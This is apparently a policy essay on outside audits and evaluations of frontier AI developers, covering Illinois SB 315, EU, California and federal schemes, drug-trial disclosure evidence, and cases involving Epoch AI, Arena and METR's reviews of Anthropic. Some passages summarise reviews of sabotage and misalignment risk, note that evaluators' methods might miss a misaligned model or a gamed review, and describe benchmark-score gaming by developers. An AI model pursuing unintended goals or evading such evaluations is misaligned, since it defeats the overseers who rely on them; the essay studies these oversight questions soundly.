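Illinois was the first American state to require yearly outside audits of the leading AI developers. The Daily Herald reported that the governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 and that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it. The audits start on 1 January 2028. They apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the largest models.

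The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the companies it covers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with these duties and examines its internal controls, but doesn't have to run its own capability evaluations.

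Suppose an auditor finds that the developer released a model before finishing the biological risk tests its framework required, and delivers its report on 1 March 2028. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the full report on its website, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove details of the tests where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The finding itself should stay in, because the developer can't remove material just to avoid embarrassment.

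If the developer finished the tests on time, found that the model was dangerous, and released it because its framework allowed that, the auditor could still report full compliance. A reader who took the audit as a safety certificate would be misled, although the developer would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model.

The law's independence requirement is fairly narrow. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't tie payment to the result. But it chooses and pays the auditor, can hire the same one every year, and can drop one that was too strict. Evidence from Gujarat and Italy suggests that this control over the auditor is the law's most important weakness. The law also doesn't define "financial interest". A narrow reading that covers only ownership would have allowed Arthur Andersen's consulting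 work for Enron.

The law sets a weaker rule for an auditor's staff than for the auditor itself. The auditor must list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, but the law doesn't require staff with conflicts to step aside. AEF-1 is stricter on this point.

The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality. The law requires the auditor to write a report but does not require or explicitly entitle it to publish the report. If the developer redacted too much, the auditor might be unable to tell the public. State officials might not notice, because they are entitled to request only a redacted version of the report.

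Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish the report faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, so bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine. The law sets no penalty for auditors who do poor work.

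The law also protects developers' employees who work on serious safety incidents. They can report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities, or to certain colleagues, without retaliation. But the protection doesn't extend to reports made to outside evaluators. The researchers who thought OpenAI had dismissed them over their contact with evaluators would have had no clear protection under this section of the law for what they told METR.

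### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of these rules that asks developers to let outsiders test their models. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. It is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act doesn't explicitly require audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026).

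Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early and genuine search finds nobody qualified. The second exception is a little worrying in a field with so few evaluators, because a developer that sets very demanding security requirements could find that nobody meets them.

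Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access to their models after release. But the detailed results go to the European AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary, which the developer writes and has to publish only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The code does not require evaluators to publish their findings.

Europe's advantage is enforcement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed a draft regulation that would let these evaluations use a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour)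 and every level of access the developer's own employees have. This right would be far stronger than any that an evaluator has negotiated, but it would belong to the Commission.

Illinois modelled its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but added audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes how much Illinois borrowed from them. Under these laws, a large developer has to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a model, it has to summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could legally report that no outside evaluators were involved. It could also truthfully report that METR had tested its model without publishing METR's findings.

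Rules elsewhere rarely require more. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on AI assessment. Ninety allowed or required self-assessment, only 30 allowed an independent third party, and some allowed either. Independent checks mostly came from existing banking and data protection rules. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Such a review protects the bank's customers but is unlikely to reveal much about what a leading model can do.

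### Licensing the evaluators

California has since begun to regulate the evaluators themselves. Kalkar and colleagues list two laws enacted there in September 2026. Under SB 813, an organisation can apply to a state agency for recognition as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if it can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Under AB 1405, AI auditors must register with the state by 2029. Official recognition would make it harder for a developer to present a friendly consultant as an independent evaluator, but SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, and neither law is a disclosure law in the ordinary sense.

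Other states have created or proposed similar schemes. In May 2026 Connecticut created a pilot with up to five IVOs. A company that passes verification can use it as supporting evidence if someone sues. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to prefer lenient verification. A bill in Ohio would let the attorney general license IVOs and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence.

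The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further than the Illinois law. It would require very large developers to have an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the standards. The bill was still under consideration in October, and its prospects look poor while President Trump opposes federal AI regulation. If it passed, a developer might be able to use its federal assessments to satisfy the Illinois law, which accepts equivalent or stricter federal requirements.

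A separate federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Evaluators would have less to fear from a developer that objected to a harsh report, but the immunity would also protect an evaluator that carelessly approved a dangerous model.

### The White House Accord

For now, the federal government relies on voluntary promises. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) is about an earlier set of federal arrangements for leading models, which officials discussed with the largest companies in August but didn't publish. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is at least public. Six companies signed it on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

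The accord is one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

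Under this arrangement the auditor reports to the company's own board, much as a listed company's financial auditor reports to a board committee. This is better than reporting to the managers whose work the auditor is checking. But a financial auditor's opinion also goes to shareholders and the public. The accord's four layers include no public report, so a company could receive a damning audit, discuss it only in private and still keep its promise.

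Trump called the standards "morally binding", CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. They seem to have no legal force, and the task force Trump later created has no announced role in enforcing them, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, proposed a stronger version in which auditors would report to boards and officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action.

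The task force and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on several deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee will aim to have met to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to check. Four weeks is little time to find an auditor without conflicts of interest, so some companies will probably choose one they already work with.

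### A proposal for independent verification organisations

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan, in which nobody both makes a rule and checks compliance with it. Legislators would decide which uses of AI need verification. A standards body would set the minimum requirements, and an oversight body would license the IVOs and inspect samples of their work. As in Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, a pooled fund would choose and pay the IVO for each job, but the law would require companies to contribute. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but it couldn't pick its own. IVOs couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

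Before testing, the IVO would record a plan stating its question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needed. It would have to document and justify any later changes, and its report would separate the planned tests from additional exploration. If a company refused to provide information, an arbitrator would decide whether it had to. If the IVO still lacked the evidence it needed, it could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't pass by withholding data.

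The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to fix something. Businesses that use the model would receive the findings relevant to their own systems. Standards bodies, policymakers and the public would get anonymous statistics from many evaluations. The public would also get a statement on each evaluation that covered what the IVO assessed, the overall result and its limitations.

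Requiring a statement for every evaluation would be a big improvement on current practice, because an evaluation could no longer end without any public notice. But the public would still see much less than METR has published under some of its contracts, and would have to trust the oversight body to notice a misleading statement. An IVO should at least remain free to publish a fuller report, subject to redactions.

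The plan also depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet. All four authors work with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in a larger role for evaluators. Their system might also be expensive for such a small field. They would extend verification well beyond the leading developers, to AI products used in areas such as schools and job recruitment. That may be right, but it would stretch the short supply of evaluators further.

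### Can auditors judge without agreed standards?

The main objection to compulsory audits is that they will be subjective. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI has nothing comparable to the rules that accountants use. Two auditors could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards were adequate without either breaking a rule, and the developer could hire the more lenient one.

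The objection applies to some audit questions much more than others. An auditor can determine fairly objectively whether a developer published a report before release or completed the tests it had promised, but it is much harder to judge whether the tests were good enough. Kalkar and colleagues would divide requirements in roughly this way and introduce the harder ones only as reliable methods became available. Until then, IVOs would have to say when a question had no validated method.

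They also want to test the evaluators, preferably by including mock cases in their normal work without telling them, as forensic laboratories sometimes do. This would show whether different evaluators reach the same answer, which their credentials can't show.

A lack of standards is a good reason to limit what an audit certifies, but it also strengthens the case for publication. When standards are missing or vague, an auditor has to rely on its own judgement, and readers need to see the reasoning to decide how much to trust that judgement.

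### When details are too dangerous to publish

Publishing some findings could help people who want to misuse a model. If an evaluator published the exact questions that got a model to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, along with the model's answers, it would be giving others the instructions. According to UK AISI, participants at an international meeting on evaluations saw the same tension between being open about methods and preventing others from reproducing a dangerous capability. They thought this tension mattered less for harmless capabilities, and left open what evaluators should share.

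Secrecy also stops developers from training models on the test questions. SecureBio keeps one set of questions entirely private and compares results on it with results on the questions it shares. It gives developers only overall scores so they can't improve their models on particular tasks.

These are good reasons to withhold details, but rarely to withhold a conclusion. A finding that a model gave novices serious help with a biological weapon is alarming, but it contains no instructions for making one. An evaluator can also publish how many questions it asked, who scored the answers and how well experts did on the same test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance that Canada's industry ministry (ISED) published on its website, recommends maximising transparency by default.

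In a few cases, publishing even the conclusion could be dangerous for a while, because announcing an unfixed weakness in a released model shows attackers where to look. Security researchers usually give the company a fixed period to repair the problem before they publish, and AI evaluators could do the same.

Under the Illinois law, developers make the first decision about what to withhold for public safety, and they have an obvious temptation to describe embarrassing material as hazardous. It is better for the evaluator to decide, as SecureBio does, using a written list of topics that models should refuse to discuss, advice from academics, civil society and governments, or both. An evaluator without expertise in biology could ask a government institute to review the draft, as long as the institute could only remove hazardous details and had to do it by a deadline.

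### What happened when drug companies could choose what to publish

There is too little experience with AI disclosure rules to judge whether they work. Drug trials provide the best substitute evidence, partly because American companies have long had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their full results before selling a drug. Researchers can therefore compare those results with what the public read.

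For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews, Linardatos and colleagues (2008) took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and looked for each one in medical journals.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
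| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

According to the journals, 94% of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51% according to the FDA. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. All 12 drugs still worked better than a placebo, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them.

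Most of the missing trials may have been well run. The damage came from selective publication, as it does when developers leave an AI assessment early. AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files. Nobody holds a complete set of evaluations, so nobody can calculate how many unfavourable ones are missing.

A 2022 update by Turner and colleagues found that reporting had improved. It examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, 15 of which the FDA hadn't judged positive. Journals reported seven of those 15 accurately, compared with three of 36 in the original study. The other eight were either unpublished or reported in a misleadingly positive way. Journals exaggerated the drugs' effect by about half as much as in the original study. Laws, journal policies and public criticism had all changed in the meantime, so the study can't show which of them helped.

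### A reporting law without fines

Since 2007, American law has required sponsors to register most trials of drugs and medical devices on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. They must generally report the results there within a year of collecting the main data, whatever the results are. Regulators clarified the rules in 2017, removing many excuses for missing the deadline.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report under the clarified rules by September 2019. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but hadn't fined anyone.

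This is a poor record for a legal duty, though far better than that of benefit corporations, only eight in 100 of which had a report when Murray looked. It suggests that a duty to publish changes behaviour even with weak enforcement, but leaves large gaps in compliance. There is some reason to expect better compliance in AI. An attorney general watching half a dozen developers can notice a missing audit more easily than a regulator overseeing thousands of trials can notice missing results. AI developers also resemble the large, experienced companies that complied best with the drug law more than they resemble a small university department.

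But the study measured whether sponsors filed results, not whether the results were complete or honest. An AI law that checked only whether a report was published could also miss incomplete or dishonest reports.

### What registration in advance adds

Registration does two things that a duty to report afterwards can't do alone. It gives outsiders a list of studies to expect, so they can notice when one is missing. It also records what the researchers planned to measure, so they can't quietly switch to a more convenient measure once they know the results.

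Suppose an evaluator tries five ways of getting a model to help with a dangerous task, and the model succeeds in 12%, 15%, 18%, 35% and 41% of attempts. The developer's danger threshold is 30%. The model passes if the evaluator uses the average score, 24%, but fails if it uses the highest, on the grounds that a determined criminal would find the best method. The evaluator could publish all five numbers and still choose the rule that gives the conclusion it prefers. If it had registered its plan, it would have chosen the rule before seeing the results.

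Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for this effect in medicine in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that one American government institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, two (8%) did.

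Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on another measure related to heart disease. Without registration, the researchers might have presented one of those as the main result. Industry co-funding was about as common in both periods, so it doesn't explain the change. But the study compares two periods, so it can't prove that registration was the cause. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved a great deal by 2000, which made it harder for any new drug to show an additional benefit. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but it shouldn't be credited with all of it.

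Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. Only nine had reported their measures correctly. The others had left out planned measures or added new ones without saying so, even though the journals had promised to enforce reporting standards. The team sent 58 letters of correction, and the journals published 23.

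In a stronger version, someone commits to publishing the results before they are known. Some journals do this by reviewing a study's plan and agreeing to print the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of 71 such studies in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary studies. Researchers may choose this route for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the difference, but a gap that large is hard to explain without selective reporting.

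AI evaluators could register their test plans in advance fairly easily. Before testing begins, the evaluator and the developer would agree on the question, the scoring rule and a publication date, and file the plan with a neutral body, such as a university or the AI Evaluator Forum. A public plan might reveal an unreleased model, so the evaluator could keep it sealed and publish only its digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can later use to check that the plan hasn't changed. The neutral body would make the plan public when the model was released or after a fixed number of months, whichever came first. Without that deadline, a developer could hide a bad result by using the model internally and never releasing it.

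Evaluators need to be free to investigate surprises, since some of the most worrying behaviour is hard to predict. A plan should allow this but require the evaluator to label what it added later and explain why. The neutral body would also need a small budget to compare finished reports with their plans, because the experience of medical journals suggests that publishers won't reliably do so.

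## What the record of AI evaluators shows

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI evaluations, so readers have to use an evaluator's published work to judge whether it has given in to pressure. Five checks can help, but none is conclusive.

| What to check | What a good record shows | What a bad record doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Has the evaluator published unfavourable findings? | It was willing to annoy at least one developer | That it softened anything, because there may have been little to criticise |
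| Did it disclose its funding before its results? | Readers could take the money into account from the start | That the money changed the results |
| Does it explain redactions? | Readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust | That the missing material was embarrassing |
| Has it abandoned any assessments? | It admits when work stops early, and gives the reason | That somebody stopped the work to bury a bad result |
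| Has it dropped any topics? | It asks awkward questions again in later reports | That a developer objected, because staff and priorities change |

Unfavourable findings are the most persuasive of these signs, but how much they prove depends on how many an honest evaluator would have published. Suppose an honest evaluator would criticise half of the safety reports it reviews, and a timid one would publish only half of those criticisms. The timid evaluator would then be almost eight times as likely as the honest one to publish five reviews in a row without any criticism. If only one safety report in ten deserved criticism, it would be just 1.3 times as likely to do so. Readers usually don't know how many of the reports deserved criticism.

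Abandoned work is the hardest sign to check, because work dropped quietly leaves no public record. One rough method is to compare the companies an evaluator says it has worked with to the companies its reports cover. METR lists Amazon among five companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments, but its Frontier Risk Report covers only the other four. This doesn't show that Amazon withdrew, since METR may have worked with it separately or never planned to publish that work, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

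### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to this collection of original mathematics problems, which can take a specialist hours or days to solve. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret so that developers couldn't train models on the answers.

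On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper on the benchmark, thanking OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions hadn't acknowledged any support from OpenAI.

In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many people who had worked on the problems didn't know about the connection to OpenAI. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six of the mathematicians hadn't known OpenAI would have access that other developers lacked. Most of the six weren't sure they would have contributed if they had known.

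Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the questions and the solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who funded the benchmark, or who could see it, until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and had never named the company. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access from the start, and it now publishes which problems OpenAI can see.

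The 50 held-back problems are a more useful safeguard than the promise, because they let Epoch check whether a model does suspiciously better on the problems its developer has seen. But with only 50 problems, a model that can really solve 25% of such problems could score anywhere from about 13% to 37% by luck. The check would therefore catch a developer that had trained heavily on the answers, but probably not one that had gained a few percentage points from them.

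In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, and it scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that this didn't show OpenAI had lied in December, because OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested. Even so, Epoch published a result that made its funder's headline number look much less impressive.

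There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its money changed any score. Epoch has a good record of publishing unfavourable findings but a bad one of disclosing its funding in time, and its contract explains the delay much better than its legal form does. As a nonprofit, Epoch had no shareholders who would gain from OpenAI's business, yet it signed an agreement that kept its own contributors from learning about the funding.

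### Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Arena began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, run mostly by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website type in a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 20 points should win about 53%. Because the best models have similar scores, a few points can move a model up several places.

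Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about 2 million contests from January 2024 to April 2025 and argued that this practice favoured a few large companies. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. A developer could publish only the score of its best variant.

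Submitting several variants and reporting only the best score raises scores even if no variant is better than the rest. If a developer submits 27 variants that all deserve a score of 1,300, and luck typically moves each measured score by about 10 points in either direction, the highest score will be around 1,320. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, their scores differed by 17 points.

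They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than 30%. Such data can help a developer train its models to please Arena's voters. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that Arena had quietly stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to voters, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names.

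Arena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It saw nothing wrong with companies trying several versions and releasing the one people liked best. It also argued that any lucky advantage soon disappears as new votes come in after a model's release. It pointed out that the 70% experiment had measured performance on a fixed set of questions rather than on Arena itself, and it disputed some of the paper's other figures. Arena agreed to change how it chose which models to show, but refused to publish scores for unreleased models because the public couldn't test them.

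Arena was right that luck affects a score less as votes accumulate, but by then the launch score has already been in the headlines. Testing many variants also lets a developer find the one that best suits voters' taste, and more votes don't remove that advantage. For example, when Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the second-place ranking of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it never released. The version it did release ranked 32nd when Arena added it. Arena said Meta hadn't followed Arena's policy as intended, tightened the policy and published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect.

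Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which had something to gain from the criticism because its models compete on the leaderboard. Cohere had also tested private variants of its own models. But other authors worked at universities, and Arena didn't deny that developers could test many variants and publish only one.

Arena's investors don't explain the practices the paper described, which developed while Arena was still an academic project funded by grants and donations. Arena announced that it was becoming a company in mid-April 2025, less than two weeks before the paper came out, and raised $100 million in May. Some of its earlier donors did have interests in AI, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which later co-led the $100 million round and also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI.

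A more likely explanation is that Arena depended on developers for models. Early access to unreleased models attracted the visitors who provided the votes. A nonprofit would have had the same dependence. We don't know whether things got worse after developers became paying customers. Arena could help answer that by publishing how many private variants each developer tests every year.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

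METR takes no payment from developers, so its work on Anthropic gives some idea of what an evaluator can achieve when fees aren't the main problem. METR's updates page lists five reviews, from October 2025 to November 2026, of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR broadly agreed, but warned that its own methods would be unreliable if a developer tried to game the review.

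By May 2026 METR was more critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. METR revised the review because Anthropic planned to change its report, and published both versions together with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). Other evaluators should do the same, so that readers can see whether a verdict became milder after the developer had read it.

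The next review, in October, was even harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic believed. But they thought this was mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they said the report was inadequate to confidently rule out misalignment. They also doubted that METR's own methods would have detected a higher risk.

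METR published this review under some of the weakest terms an evaluator can accept. Anthropic had the right to veto it and to redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR didn't change any of its conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism on that occasion. It is weaker evidence about the veto, because the public would probably not have heard if Anthropic had ever used one.

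### The November reports

On 5 November METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One assessed the speed-up directly, using the internal data and interviews described earlier. The other checked what Anthropic had told the public in August.

Anthropic's danger threshold was a doubling of the usual pace of progress. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that the overall figure might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed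 readers better than "less than two".

The public wording accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but readers couldn't have known how close that guess was to the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

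METR published this finding while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. That took courage, but the finding may not have hurt Anthropic, since investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and called the work a good illustration of the value of evaluators. The October review is therefore better evidence of METR's independence, because no customer or investor wants to hear that a company can't rule out misalignment.

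METR staff also seem free to go beyond the official text. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her view doesn't contradict the more cautious review, which was about the models Anthropic had in July.

### What METR could and couldn't explain

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's November conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains the redactions unusually thoroughly. A table lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evidence METR couldn't discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

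Some of the cuts METR had explained earlier were much smaller. METR's Lucas Sato listed what the organization had removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. In the November assessment, METR had to say that some of the missing evidence did affect its conclusions.

Such an explanation shows how much a conclusion depends on hidden material, but not whether the developer had a good reason to hide it. In its review of the February report, METR said it hadn't examined whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to withhold non-public evidence. A developer can also remove passages from its own report before the evaluator's review appears. METR saw five passages in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that were missing from the public version (METR, 2026). Readers may therefore be unable to see everything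 a review covers, even when the review itself has no redactions.

McCandlish gave two reasons for the cuts in November: the details were commercially sensitive, and publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The second reason is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because METR would presumably agree that it shouldn't help other developers speed up. But it would also justify hiding almost any evidence about what makes AI research faster, including evidence that embarrassed Anthropic. An independent reader with access to both versions, such as a government institute, could judge whether Anthropic had cut more than it needed to.

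For the November assessment, METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, such as the work involved. But the check would have been a valuable test of Anthropic's commitment to safety, and the public knows only that it was dropped, because METR disclosed that.

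METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, but it would have been safer to take the person off the project when the talks began. METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access, which may be why it recorded Anthropic's reasons for the redactions without challenging them.

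### What can explain the differences

| | Epoch AI and FrontierMath | Arena up to April 2025 | METR's reviews in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Academic project about to become a company | Nonprofit |
| Support from the assessed developers | OpenAI paid for the benchmark | Access to models, and some donations | No payment, but free tokens and access |
| Terms of publication | Epoch couldn't name its funder | Developers could leave private scores unpublished | A veto in October, redaction rights in November |
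| Main problem | Late disclosure | Selective results | Missing evidence |

Legal form explains the least about the three evaluators' problems. Two were nonprofits, and their problems were quite different. The third had problems before it had any investors to satisfy.

Funding explains more in Epoch's case, because OpenAI could demand secrecy in return for paying for the benchmark. But METR refused payment and still accepted a veto in October, and Arena sold no evaluations at the time, yet its rules let developers hide their worst results. In all three cases, a developer could limit what the public learned, through a contract or the evaluator's own rules. These publication terms also explain the type of problem in each case. Epoch disclosed its funding late because it couldn't talk about its funder, and Arena's private testing produced selective results.

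This fits the earlier evidence on contracts, but three cases are too few to separate the effects of legal form, funding and publication terms. Even if each has only two versions, there are eight possible combinations, and the cases cover at most three. Some of the differences must also come from the work itself, since Epoch made a benchmark, Arena ranked models by users' votes and METR reviewed documents and data. The developers differed too, and a less tolerant company than Anthropic might have vetoed the October review under the same contract.

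The table also includes only cases that became public. A contractor complained about Epoch, outside researchers investigated Arena, and METR reported on itself. An evaluator that quietly dropped a finding would not appear if nobody was willing to talk about it.

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of developer-funded and independently funded AI evaluations. The closest study is probably *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), in which Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues compared developers' own reports with evaluations by outsiders. They found that developers' reporting on matters such as bias was sparse and often superficial, while the outsiders' work was broader and more rigorous. That is a good argument for having outside evaluators, but it doesn't show whether they do better work when someone other than the developer pays them.

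The main obstacle to a proper study is the small number of evaluations. An effect as large as the one the Cochrane review found for company sponsorship would raise the share of favourable results from 50% to about 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need roughly 195 evaluations each from funded and unfunded evaluators. METR's own list contains 15 model evaluation reports in three and a half years. Researchers could use fewer evaluations if funded and unfunded evaluators tested the same models, because differences between models would matter less. But developers would have to give several evaluators the same access, and the evaluators would have to agree in advance on what counted as a favourable result.

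### Do evaluators end up serving developers?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) think evaluation mostly helps developers, however honest the evaluators are. They see this as a larger problem than the details of contracts and funding.

The campaigners argue that an evaluation protects people only if somebody can stop a dangerous model, and they know of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked or even delayed. They say evaluators also attract money and talented people that might otherwise have gone into campaigning for laws that could stop such models. In their view, developers can present the evaluators as partners, and politicians may take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent.

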